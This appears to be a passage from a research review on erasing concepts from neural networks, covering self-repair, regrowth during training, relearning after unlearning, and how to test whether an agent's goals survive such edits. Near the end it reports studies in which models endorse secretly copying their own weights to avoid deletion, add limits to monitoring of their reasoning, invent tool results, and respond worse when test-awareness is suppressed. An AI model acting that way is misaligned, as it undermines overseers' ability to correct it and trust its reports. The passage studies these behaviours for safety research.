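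Rupa and Andy's edit removed only one direction and left part of the signal in place. Later layers may have relied on what remained, although Rupa and Andy conclude that those layers derive the signal again. The model still recited the passages after the edit, with the average probability of each token down by only 5 to 11%. Rupa and Andy infer that recitation does not depend on the signal, but this inference is weakened because the signal never disappeared completely and had partly returned before the model produced its output.

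One precaution is to delete a concept's direction at every layer, because later layers can restore a direction deleted at only one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) did this at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, using a direction associated with asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Such replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. The paper did not compare this with a one-layer edit, so the results don't show how much deleting the direction at every layer helped. This method also cannot stop a concept from returning along a different direction, so concept scrubbing fits a new eraser at each layer.

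### Looped transformers

If a network runs the same layers several times, later passes can recompute what an edit removed in an earlier pass. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid compared two such models with an ordinary transformer. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two closing layers. The ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs each of its 64 layers once.

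For each word, the researchers estimated the direction at a given layer that on average raises the word's score later in the computation. They then took questions the model had answered correctly, deleted the direction of a concept the answer depended on, and counted how many answers stayed correct. In a broader test, they deleted the ten word directions that together best reproduced the activation at each position. They edited the middle layers of loops 2, 3 and 4 in Ouro, and three successive stages of the repetitions in Huginn.

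| Edit | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, whole range | 26 of 36 | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| One direction, early part only | not tested | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |
| One direction, last part only | not tested | 32 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| Ten directions, whole range | 23 of 36 | 0 of 42 | 1 of 28 |
| Ten directions, early part only | not tested | 6 of 42 | 27 of 28 |
| Ten directions, last part only | not tested | 0 of 42 | 0 of 28 |
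| Ten directions of random words, whole range | 35 of 36 | 37 of 42 | 26 of 28 |

The early part is loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last stage in Huginn. Ouro's answers did not change after the single deletion in loop 2, which could reflect redundancy, but another experiment provides better evidence of rebuilding. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another, such as one country with a different one. The answer changed to match in 38% of 192 trials when they maintained the replacement through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. When the loop 2 replacement failed to change the answer, the new answer typically ranked seventh among all tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was first again.

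Ouro behaves this way because its developers trained it to predict the next word at the end of every loop, not just the last. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop has to compute the underlying concepts again. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the researchers could read the concept of Italy in both loop 2 and loop 3 but could not trace it directly from one to the other. So an edit that begins in loop 2 must continue through every remaining loop.

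Replacements still often fail when the edit starts late, because the original answer is already well established by loop 4. Replacing the concept in loop 4 alone worked in 25% of trials. Deleting the concept in the last loop alone left 32 correct answers, only slightly more than the 30 left by deleting it in all three loops.

Huginn also restores what an early edit removes, but it draws on a different source, an encoding of the prompt that it receives at every repetition. When the researchers cut off this encoding from the eighth repetition onwards, the typical rank of the right answer fell from 11th to 2,749th within one repetition. When they substituted the encoding of another prompt, the final answer changed to fit that prompt in all 30 tests. A concept deleted in the second-to-last stage can therefore come back from the prompt, and even deleting ten directions there changed only one answer.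 The model has little time to undo an edit in the last stage, and adding earlier edits gains almost nothing. Another reason, according to Wang and Reid, is that a direction found for one stage stops being meaningful about two repetitions away.

The results for Qwen3.6-27B do not show whether an ordinary transformer restores a deleted concept, because Wang and Reid edited layers 24 to 48 together and never edited only part of that range. The ten-direction edit did less damage to Qwen than to Ouro, but this difference is also hard to interpret. Fifty word directions accounted for 4.3% of the variation in Qwen's activations and 21.5% in Ouro's, so the same edit probably removed much less from Qwen. For all three models, the evidence consists of answers and word ranks. Wang and Reid did not train new probes for the deleted concepts.

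### Restoration from context

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training examples were all undamaged, but the larger model still gave the right next number about half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words.

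To locate the recovery, they ran a model on a damaged prompt, replaced the activation at one position with its value from the undamaged prompt, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. At the first layer of the larger of the small models, replacing an activation at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model predicts the next number. The language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. Disabling all eight attention heads in any one layer of the small model made little difference on average, so recovery did not depend on a single specialised layer.

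When recovery succeeded in the small model, the activation at the last position stayed close to its undamaged version, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When recovery failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. Successful recovery therefore meant that the internal state, as well as the output score, nearly matched the undamaged model's. But the model may not have repaired the damaged positions. Later layers may have stopped using them and relied on the rest of the sequence.

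Garg and Beck treat this as a separate problem from self-repair, since nothing inside the network was disabled. The comparison is still useful for edits made at only some positions. If a model can infer a corrupted word from the remaining context, it may also be able to infer a concept that an edit removed from that word. An edit that removes the concept from every position leaves much less information from which to infer it.

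### Models and concepts not yet tested

A linearly erased concept can become readable again in later layers, but it is unknown how often this happens in large language models. The fullest test across layers used BERT, which fills in missing words rather than generating text. The recovery in Pythia-70M followed the deletion of a single direction. Jiang erased concepts from Mamba models but checked for them only at the edited layer, so it is unknown whether Mamba's running state allows a similar recovery. Garg and Beck did not test models like Mamba, mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their MLP weights), or models that look up documents as they answer.

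The concepts in these tests were also easy to infer again. A visible word nearly determines its part of speech, and a verb's number follows from its subject. A later layer usually cannot infer a statement's truth from its words alone, so it would have to recall the relevant fact again, and a later edit leaves fewer layers to do this. A model that writes out its reasoning might recover an erased concept another way, because each word it writes becomes new input to its first layer, before the edit applies.

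## Whether further training rebuilds an erased concept

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, so it can build a new representation of a concept that an edit removed. A researcher who only runs the edited model can ignore this, but it matters if the simulated agent is meant to keep learning after the edit, because it may relearn the concept from its training data.

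### The two-layer linear model

Fel and colleagues analyse the simplest network in which a deleted concept can regrow. An encoder W turns the input x into hidden activations Wx, a projection P deletes the directions that carry the concept, and output weights w compute a prediction from the rest:

ŷ = wᵀPWx.

The network first learns a task that depends on the concept. The researchers then switch on the projection and continue training without changing it.

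Let s be the concept's value in the input, and let δ be the error, meaning the prediction minus the target. With squared error, gradient descent changes the encoder's weights on s in proportion to

−(Pw) E(δs),

where E is the average over the training data. The first factor, Pw, is the part of the output weights that survives the projection, which the network already uses to read other features. The second factor measures how closely the error follows the concept. It is zero in the fully trained network, but once the projection removes the concept's contribution to the prediction, the error follows the concept closely. Neither factor depends on a trace of the concept getting past the projection, so regrowth begins with the first training step even if the deletion was perfect.

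Nothing in the deleted directions can affect the output, so they receive no gradient. The old copy of the concept therefore stays unchanged upstream of the projection, while training builds a new copy along Pw.

For example, suppose a network must predict 3c + 2s, where c and s are independent and each is +1 or −1. Its two hidden units hold c and s, with output weights of 3 and 2, so its predictions are perfect. Deleting the second unit's direction leaves a prediction of 3c and an error of −2s. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first training step changes only the weight from s to the first unit, raising it from 0 to 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06. The first unit now holds c + 0.06s, and the prediction is 3c + 0.18s. This restores 9% of the influence of s, the erased concept, and a second step brings it to 17%. Further training can return the prediction to 3c + 2s.

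By then c and s share the first unit. If a researcher deletes that direction as well, the network loses c too.

Deeper networks with a residual stream behave similarly. Fel and colleagues show that every block before the edit receives a gradient that pushes it to write the concept into directions that later layers read. Only the output weights of the last block before the edit cannot change how they write to the deleted directions. Earlier blocks can, because the blocks between them and the edit may move that information to other directions.

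### When the concept regrows

The formula also shows when the linear model does not rebuild the concept. If the error is unrelated to the concept, as it would be if the new training task did not depend on the concept, E(δs) is zero and nothing drives regrowth. The same is true if the projection removes every direction that the output uses, because Pw is then zero. Regrowth also requires an encoder that can still learn and an input that still contains the concept. If the encoder is frozen, the output weights can only use what the projection leaves.

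The first condition is a problem for simulated concept elimination. People who have the concept of truth wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a model predicts that text better if it has the concept too. Further training on ordinary text would therefore tend to restore the concept. An agent that had really replaced one of its concepts with a better one might face no pressure to relearn the old one.

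A concept may regrow only partly if training is short and other features can stand in for it. Fel and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which the network learns all its coefficients at the same basic rate. Suppose the concept has a correlation of 0.95 with a feature that the projection leaves alone. The network first quickly comes to rely more on both, then slowly shifts its reliance from the other feature back to the concept. If training stops between these two phases, the concept has regained 53% of its former influence, but only 2.1% of the extra loss caused by the deletion remains. Without the correlation, the concept would have to regain 86% of its influence to bring the loss down that far. Recovered performance can therefore overstate how much of the concept has returned. With or without the correlation, the concept regains all of its influence if training continues to the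 end.

### Repeating the deletion during training

A researcher might try to prevent regrowth by finding the concept's new direction at regular intervals and deleting that instead. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one nonlinear block before the edit and one after it. The best possible accuracy on the task was 0.792 with the concept and 0.608 without it.

With the original deletion still in place, the network returned to the best possible accuracy within 100 training steps, and a linear probe recovered the concept perfectly. Deleting the concept's new direction during the first 1,000 steps lowered accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56. That is below the best accuracy possible without the concept, because the new direction also carried other features.

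When they refitted the deletion every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt the concept in linear form each time. After 600 to 800 steps, a fresh deletion had little effect, and accuracy stayed within 0.01 of the maximum. The network had learned to use the kind of nonlinear trace that linear erasure can leave behind. Just before each refit, a linear probe explained only 12 to 27% of the variation in the concept, compared with 95 to 96% for a nonlinear probe.

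It is unclear how often a researcher must refit to cause this change. These results come from five runs, but in a separate single run with the same interval, the concept was still linear after 6,000 steps. In that experiment, the nonlinear form appeared only with refitting at least once every 10 steps.

Some methods keep a concept deleted while a language model learns. One is concept ablation during fine-tuning, which Fel and colleagues credit to Casademunt and colleagues (2025). In their own language-model experiments, Fel and colleagues used penalties instead. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training normally makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects. They penalised the model for relying on a direction that represents sycophancy.

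With the most effective penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before this training, while the model still learned from the preference data. The concept's direction moved somewhat, as the original direction's score at telling sycophantic answers from others fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe still scored a perfect 1. So training can shift a concept to a partly new direction without bringing back the behaviour, at least while the penalty remains. The penalty was meant to stop the model from using the concept, not to remove it, so this was not a test of whether an erased concept regrows.

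### Relearning after pruning

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. This training lasted three epochs, or passes through the data. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task for up to eight epochs.

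The table shows the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
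| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did much more damage than removing the place-name neurons, so the ranking did not identify the neurons most important to its performance. The pruned model also ended up performing better than the original, which suggests that the original had not finished learning the task. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be learning that the intact model would also have done with more training.

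Before pruning, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer of DistilBERT. After retraining, the largest share was two layers earlier. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread more evenly across layers. These figures come from ranking neurons within each model, so they show where the response to place names is strongest, but not how strong it is.

Many of the neurons that came to respond to place names had previously responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it also responded to "Damascus" and "Palestinian". This resembles the linear model, in which a concept regrows along a direction already used for something else. But the relation was loose, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. The retraining data also contained thousands of labelled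 place names, so the models could have relearned the concept from the labels even if none of it had remained.

### What the speed of relearning shows

Researchers can compare the edited model with one that never learned the material to test whether further training recovers what remained of the concept or teaches it from scratch. If the edited model learns the material faster, something useful probably remained in its weights.

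Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared two models that behaved almost identically. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model, so the advantage must have come from weights that the bilingual model had kept. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

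This remaining structure need not have affected the model's behaviour before retraining. Two small linear networks show why. Both predict 3c. In the first, a second hidden unit holds 3s, but its output weight is zero. In the second network, that unit is empty. After one step of training towards 3c + 2s with a learning rate of 0.01, the first network predicts 3c + 0.36s and the second predicts 3c + 0.18s. The first learns twice as fast because it already has a copy of s, although its earlier predictions did not depend on that copy. Fast relearning is therefore evidence that the network still held information about the concept, but not that it was using that information.

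In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how large the difference in speed can be. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and removed knowledge of biology in four ways. One was RMU, a method that retrains a finished model so that unwanted text produces activations in a random direction. Two left articles out of the training data. The fourth let biology articles update only a small set of attention heads and neurons, which the researchers set to zero after training. They then trained every model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model with nothing removed.

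| How biology was removed | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and three related subjects left out | 350 | 92 million |
| Biology confined to a few components, then zeroed | 350 | 92 million |

Even the models that had seen no biology articles caught up within 350 steps, so recovery alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. The RMU model's speed is better evidence, since it needed only a seventh as many steps. But the number of steps also depends on where a model starts, and the model with the zeroed components began with the worst predictions on biology, which may explain some of its slowness. Biology is also a whole field, and a single concept could behave differently.

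Image generators can also recover erased concepts quickly. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that concepts removed by two common methods often reappeared after light fine-tuning, and conclude that the methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. But one of their tests used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. DreamBooth might teach the concept just as quickly to a generator that never learned it, so such a test needs a comparison with one.

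How quickly a model recovers an erased concept also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, for three removal methods, text with the same sentence structure as the removed material restored it more effectively than text on the same topic. A model may therefore seem to recover a concept quickly in part because the new examples bring back a familiar form of answer.

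Slow relearning is also inconclusive. *UNO* (2025) compared edited image generators with ones retrained without the removed images. After 50 updates on those images, all the edited generators trained on faces had recovered more than the retrained one, while all those trained on handwritten digits had recovered less. An edited generator can hardly contain less information about a digit than one never trained on it, so the slower recovery probably has another cause. For instance, the edit may have changed the weights in a way that makes the digit harder to learn.

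## What an experiment must show before unchanged values count as evidence

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, has agents manage a portfolio with low emissions and high profits as rival goals. Suppose a researcher adapts this setup to test whether an agent would keep its goal after losing the concept that defines it. The agent's goal is low emissions. In each round it reads about two companies, one that emits less and one that earns more, and invests in one. It picks the lower emitter in 90 of 100 rounds. The researcher then erases the concept "low emitter" at a middle layer, keeping the weights fixed so that the agent cannot relearn it. The agent again picks the lower emitter in 90 of 100 rounds.

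In this example, the agent's values are robust if it would still protect the climate without the concept, perhaps by avoiding coal and steel, and fragile if it would turn to profit or pick at random. The agent's continued choice of low emitters seems to favour robust values, but an agent that cannot tell low emitters from high ones can keep choosing low emitters only if something else in the descriptions, such as the industry, correlates with low emissions. Otherwise the concept must have survived the edit or come back.

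The researcher must also define how small a change counts as "unchanged." With 100 rounds before the edit and 100 after, chance could hide a real drop of about eight percentage points. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers and decided before their main runs that two kinds of damage would count as equal only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.1 points of zero. The interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016, which met this criterion. Testing the emissions agent with a margin of two points would take more than a thousand rounds in each condition. The researcher also needs unedited runs of the same length, because goals can drift without any edit. In *Technical Report*, agents' stated goals moved further from the assigned one as one phase of the task grew longer.

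### What each view predicts

The four explanations of the agent's unchanged choices make different predictions.

| View | Refitted linear probe at the edited layer | Probes at later layers | Joint ablation | Graded doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare components take over | Fails | Concept returns | Removing the spares too costs more than the separate losses added up | Spares contribute little at first, then more as the signal weakens |
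| The edit releases opposition | Fails | Concept stays absent | Removing the counterweights too costs nothing more | Counterweights oppose the choice at first, then less as the signal weakens |
| The edit leaves the concept in place | Succeeds | Succeeds | Deleting the remaining directions too changes the choices | Weakening the deleted direction hardly affects the choices |
| Thorough erasure removes the concept | Fails, as do nonlinear probes | Concept stays absent | No suspected backup matters more than before | Choices hardly change, and no later component compensates |

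Probes cannot distinguish released opposition from the simple absence of the concept, because neither leaves anything for a probe to detect. In both cases the edit worked, and the agent chose by industry or some other cue. The only difference is whether an opposing effect had been cancelling much of the concept's push towards the low emitter.

Real results may fit more than one row, since a spare component may be reading a copy of the concept that the edit missed. The bottom row also assumes that the agent doesn't need the concept to make its choices. If it does, a thorough erasure should change them.

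### How much unchanged choices are worth

The following probabilities are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that if the edit took hold, the agent's choices stay the same with probability 0.8 when its values are robust and 0.2 when they are fragile. If the edit failed, they stay the same with probability 0.95 in both cases. Let t be the probability that the edit took hold. Then

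P(unchanged, given robust values) = 0.8t + 0.95(1 − t)

P(unchanged, given fragile values) = 0.2t + 0.95(1 − t).

| | t = 0.3 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, given robust values | 0.905 | 0.808 |
| Unchanged, given fragile values | 0.725 | 0.238 |
| Ratio in favour of robust values | 1.25 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

A researcher who starts at even odds that the values are robust should move to only 56% in the first case, but to 77% in the second. Even a perfect edit would give a ratio of only 4 to 1, because fragile values sometimes produce the same choices by luck or through other cues.

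Unchanged choices also make it less likely that the edit took hold. With t = 0.3 and even odds on the values, that probability falls from 0.3 to 0.18.

Changed choices would be more informative at t = 0.3, favouring fragile values by 2.9 to 1 if a failed edit changes the choices only 5% of the time. If collateral damage raised that rate to 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.4 to 1.

Unchanged choices are more informative when the edit has passed checks, because each pass raises t, the probability that the edit took hold. Suppose a check passes 90% of the edits that took hold and 20% of those that failed. Passing one check raises t from 0.3 to 0.66, a second raises it to 0.90, and a third to about 0.98. These figures hold only if the checks fail independently. Three linear probes that all miss the same nonlinear trace provide little more evidence than one.

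### The checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, since an edit that fails one of them needs no further testing until the researcher has improved it.

1. **Refit linear probes at the edited layer and every later one.** This catches an edit that missed a copy, and a concept that later layers rebuild, as they partly did in Rupa and Andy's small model. The probe and the edit must act on the same vector. Jiang found that this can go wrong unnoticed in Mamba, whose blocks return their own output separately from the running stream. Reading only the stream gives its state one block too early, which differed from the right vector by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. A successful probe means that the edit did not take hold, but it does not show that the agent still uses the concept. In a recurrent network in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), half of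 one kind of information was still decodable after fine-tuning, although the network's use of it had fallen to about 1% of the original level.

2. **Add nonlinear probes.** These catch traces that linear erasure leaves behind and that an MLP layer could use. One kind of nonlinear probe is not enough. Jiang cites a 2022 experiment by Ravfogel and others in which an erasure that defeated one such probe gave no protection against another.

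3. **Compare the edit with random subspaces of equal size.** This catches damage that any edit of that size would do. It can also expose an edit that did almost nothing. Jiang treats the deletion of a single direction as uninterpretable unless that direction carries at least three times as much of the variation as a random one. Equal size may still be too weak a standard, because two edits of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends matching edits by their effect on the model instead. It also tests a stricter control, which rebuilds the direction after randomly reversing the labels, but finds that such a direction can keep much of the original.

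4. **Vary the dose.** Weakening the concept in steps catches two mistakes: reading a counterweight's retreat as the arrival of a spare, and reversing the concept while meaning only to remove it. The researcher should record each later component's contribution before the edit as well, since a gradual spare and a counterweight can have the same slope.

5. **Ablate the suspected backups together.** This catches spares that look unimportant one at a time. Conditional co-ablation can supply the list of suspects. Kousar and Zia found that removing every block of one type from their image models did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added up. Scrambled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage depended on what the blocks computed. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, however, scrambled changes reproduced most of the extra damage, so joint ablations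 need random controls too. Partial edits raise the same problem. In models where two neurons carried most of a true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both slightly moved later components by more than the two separate effects combined. They attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron carries when a researcher changes only the other.

6. **Include a task that must fail if the concept is gone.** This catches a surviving concept that every probe has missed. The researcher could ask the agent to rank companies by emissions, using pairs from the same industry and of the same size, so that no other cue helps. A score above chance means that the agent still has the concept. Ranking the same companies by profit should remain easy, otherwise the edit has damaged more than the concept.

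The choice of task in the last check needs care. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT, including negation, and passed 8 of 11 checks that the edits affected the right tasks. One negation task, with 96.3% accuracy before the edit, may not have needed what the edit removed. The paper says this accuracy left no room to detect a drop, but a score that high can fall a long way. In another test, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

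A stronger version of this check uses a model whose behaviour depends on the concept by design. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints to its Python code when it was being evaluated. When they added a vector to its activations that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated, it wrote code as it did in deployment. They had built the vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not simply have captured the new habit. A researcher could train a second emissions agent to follow only the concept. If the edit leaves that agent's choices unchanged too, unchanged choices in the first agent are weak evidence.

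### Deletion and revision

Even if the edit passes every check, the agent has only lost a distinction. An agent that improves its picture of the world usually gains new concepts and some way of relating the old ones to them, and De Blanc's proposal is about that relation.

Besides the map φ from the new ontology to the old, de Blanc's method uses a second map, written φ⁻¹, that translates back. To test the pair, one starts with a state in the new ontology, translates it into the old one, works out there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The answer should match the new ontology's own prediction. For the new ontology's predictions, the mismatch is

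Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ),

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new ontologies, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The program minimised this together with the same quantity in the other direction and two terms for what the agent sees. It started from random maps, got stuck at several different solutions, and kept the best of ten.

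In the corridor example, the agent's goal was the right-hand end, which exists in both ontologies. A goal in the interior shows more clearly what the map does. Suppose the agent had wanted to be at the third of the four old locations. De Blanc's φ maps the new fourth location to the old third, and the new middle location to the old second with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The five new locations therefore get utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The goal has moved to the fourth location, and the middle location, which the agent had never considered, has about half the fourth's value.

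Suppose a researcher instead deletes whatever distinguishes the old second and third locations. The agent still believes the corridor has four locations, and there is no fifth for it to value. But it cannot tell the location it wants from its neighbour.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old locations, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but not for the new middle location, which does so with a probability of only 0.276 and usually returns as one of its neighbours. The old ontology has no location that corresponds to it, and deleting a concept cannot reproduce this part of an ontology revision.

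The emissions agent could face a similar change if it learns to separate a company's own emissions from those of its suppliers. A software company that buys a lot of hardware might be low on the first measure and high on the second. Erasing "low emitter", however well the edit works, cannot show whether the agent would then try to lower the first measure, the second or their sum. The agent's choices might collapse after the erasure even though it would have adapted easily to the new distinction, or survive because it avoids coal even though it would have adapted badly.

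Deleting a concept from a model is a poor match even for cases where a concept drops out of an agent's picture of the world. A believer who loses faith in God no longer uses the concept to describe the world but still has it and can follow a sermon, whereas a model cannot represent an erased concept at all. Unchanged choices after a real revision of the agent's world picture would not always be good news either. According to LessWrong, the worst outcome of an ontological crisis in a very capable system could come from old goals that stay in use.

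### Patching and training as alternatives

With activation patching, the researcher would copy the internal signal for "high emitter" from another prompt into the agent while it reads about a low emitter. If the agent's choice follows the concept, it should then avoid the company. Patching keeps the activations closer to normal than deletion does, but it can also change the choice through a pathway that is normally dormant.

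Patching shows that an activation is enough to produce an answer, but it doesn't show that the model needs any particular part of that activation. Jiang patched activations at layer 22 of a Mamba model trained on parity. This restored 97.5% of the difference in scores between an intact and a corrupted input, even though deleting any single direction there did not reduce performance. The agent's ontology also stays the same, because the agent still sorts companies into high and low emitters and only gets one of them wrong.

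Training a model to hold new beliefs comes closer to a revision. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a language model a false belief: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights that appear to store the fact, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the third method, they generated 40,000 varied documents set in a world where the claim is true and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested 24 claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

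Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompting made the models use the claim in related tasks, but they often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claim in tasks several steps removed from it and mostly defended it over four rounds of debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with training by teaching models to accept whatever facts the prompt lists. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting but easier to dislodge than those from training on documents.

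Document training was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. A model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Replacing a basic concept is likely to contradict much of what a model has learned, so it may be among the hardest changes to train in. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and say that whole systems of belief may behave differently.

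Training a belief into a model also leaves open whether the change took hold. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other belief of a model, which may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a standard truth probe classed most of the implanted claims as true, but a probe trained specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods detected all but the most plausible. They caution that the second result does not prove the model disbelieves the claims, because the probe may have detected some quirk of the synthetic documents.

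### The nearest experiments

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to replace the concept that defines a language model's goal and then test the goal. Some experiments change the model's environment but not its goal. In *EvoBelief* (2026), the key that opens a door changes without warning halfway through a series of games, and the agent has to revise its rules. But its task is still to lift a box, and boxes have not changed.

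The closest experiment is in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, in which a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents from a fictional 2027 where a research consortium has found that advanced language models are moral persons. That finding changes which things count as moral persons, a concept that matters to many values. On 50 questions about a model that had stolen from its user, Qwen sided with the thief 38% of the time after training and almost never before. Putting the story in the prompt, without the training, had a larger effect.

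In longer automated conversations, the trained model changed most when the subject was AI welfare. It called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one about deleting another AI system, it behaved much as before. In a sixth, it began inventing tool results, which made the comparison useless. The researcher suggests that the model may need a cue such as "2027" to apply the belief. If so, its unchanged behaviour at work shows that the belief was inactive there. The failed erasure has the same problem. The experiment used only five conversations per scenario, and the researcher did not claim to have measured goals separately from behaviour.

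Other experiments change a model's beliefs about itself. *Consciousness Cluster* describes training GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings. The trained model expressed sadness about shutdown and a wish for more autonomy, neither of which was in the examples. When invited to edit a proposal for monitoring models' reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It remained cooperative, and the effects were weaker in two open models. The model may have formed new preferences because of a new belief, or it may have learned to play the role of a conscious AI.

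Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used a control that could also be used in the emissions experiment. They trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone who felt, for example, incapable. The models then chose answers that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question absent from the training. As a control, they trained three models on neutral reactions to the same events, and this did not reproduce the pattern. The belief also affected behaviour, since models trained to feel incapable were about three to six times as likely as those trained to feel capable to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly.

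Changing activations directly has also produced broad shifts. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, added a direction that makes models agree that they are conscious. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 7.04, and their survey answers on religion, values and hope moved closer to those of people. Ratings rose to 7.54 for animals, 6.99 for natural objects and 6.82 for technology, while the rating for humans stayed near 7. The models had almost stopped distinguishing animals from technology, which looks more like the loss of a distinction than a new view of minds. A general tendency to give high ratings could explain part of the increase.

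Suppressing a concept has also changed a deployed model's behavior. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic researchers reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, and that this sometimes made misaligned responses more frequent. But the model's goals may not have changed, because whether a situation is a test affects when a model acts on its goals, even if those goals don't refer to tests.

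*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts the earlier experiment that produced the widest change in a model's picture of the world. Training on just archaic bird names gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in another. A model that answers as if it lived in the 19th century has lost or replaced many concepts at once, so a natural next step would be to give it a goal stated in modern terms.

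A direct test for the emissions agent would start by training it on documents from a world that has replaced the single emissions figure with separate figures for companies' own emissions and their suppliers'. A second copy of the agent would train on the same number of documents about something else. The researcher would then give both agents pairs of companies that the old and new measures rank differently, using prompts that contain none of the documents' vocabulary.
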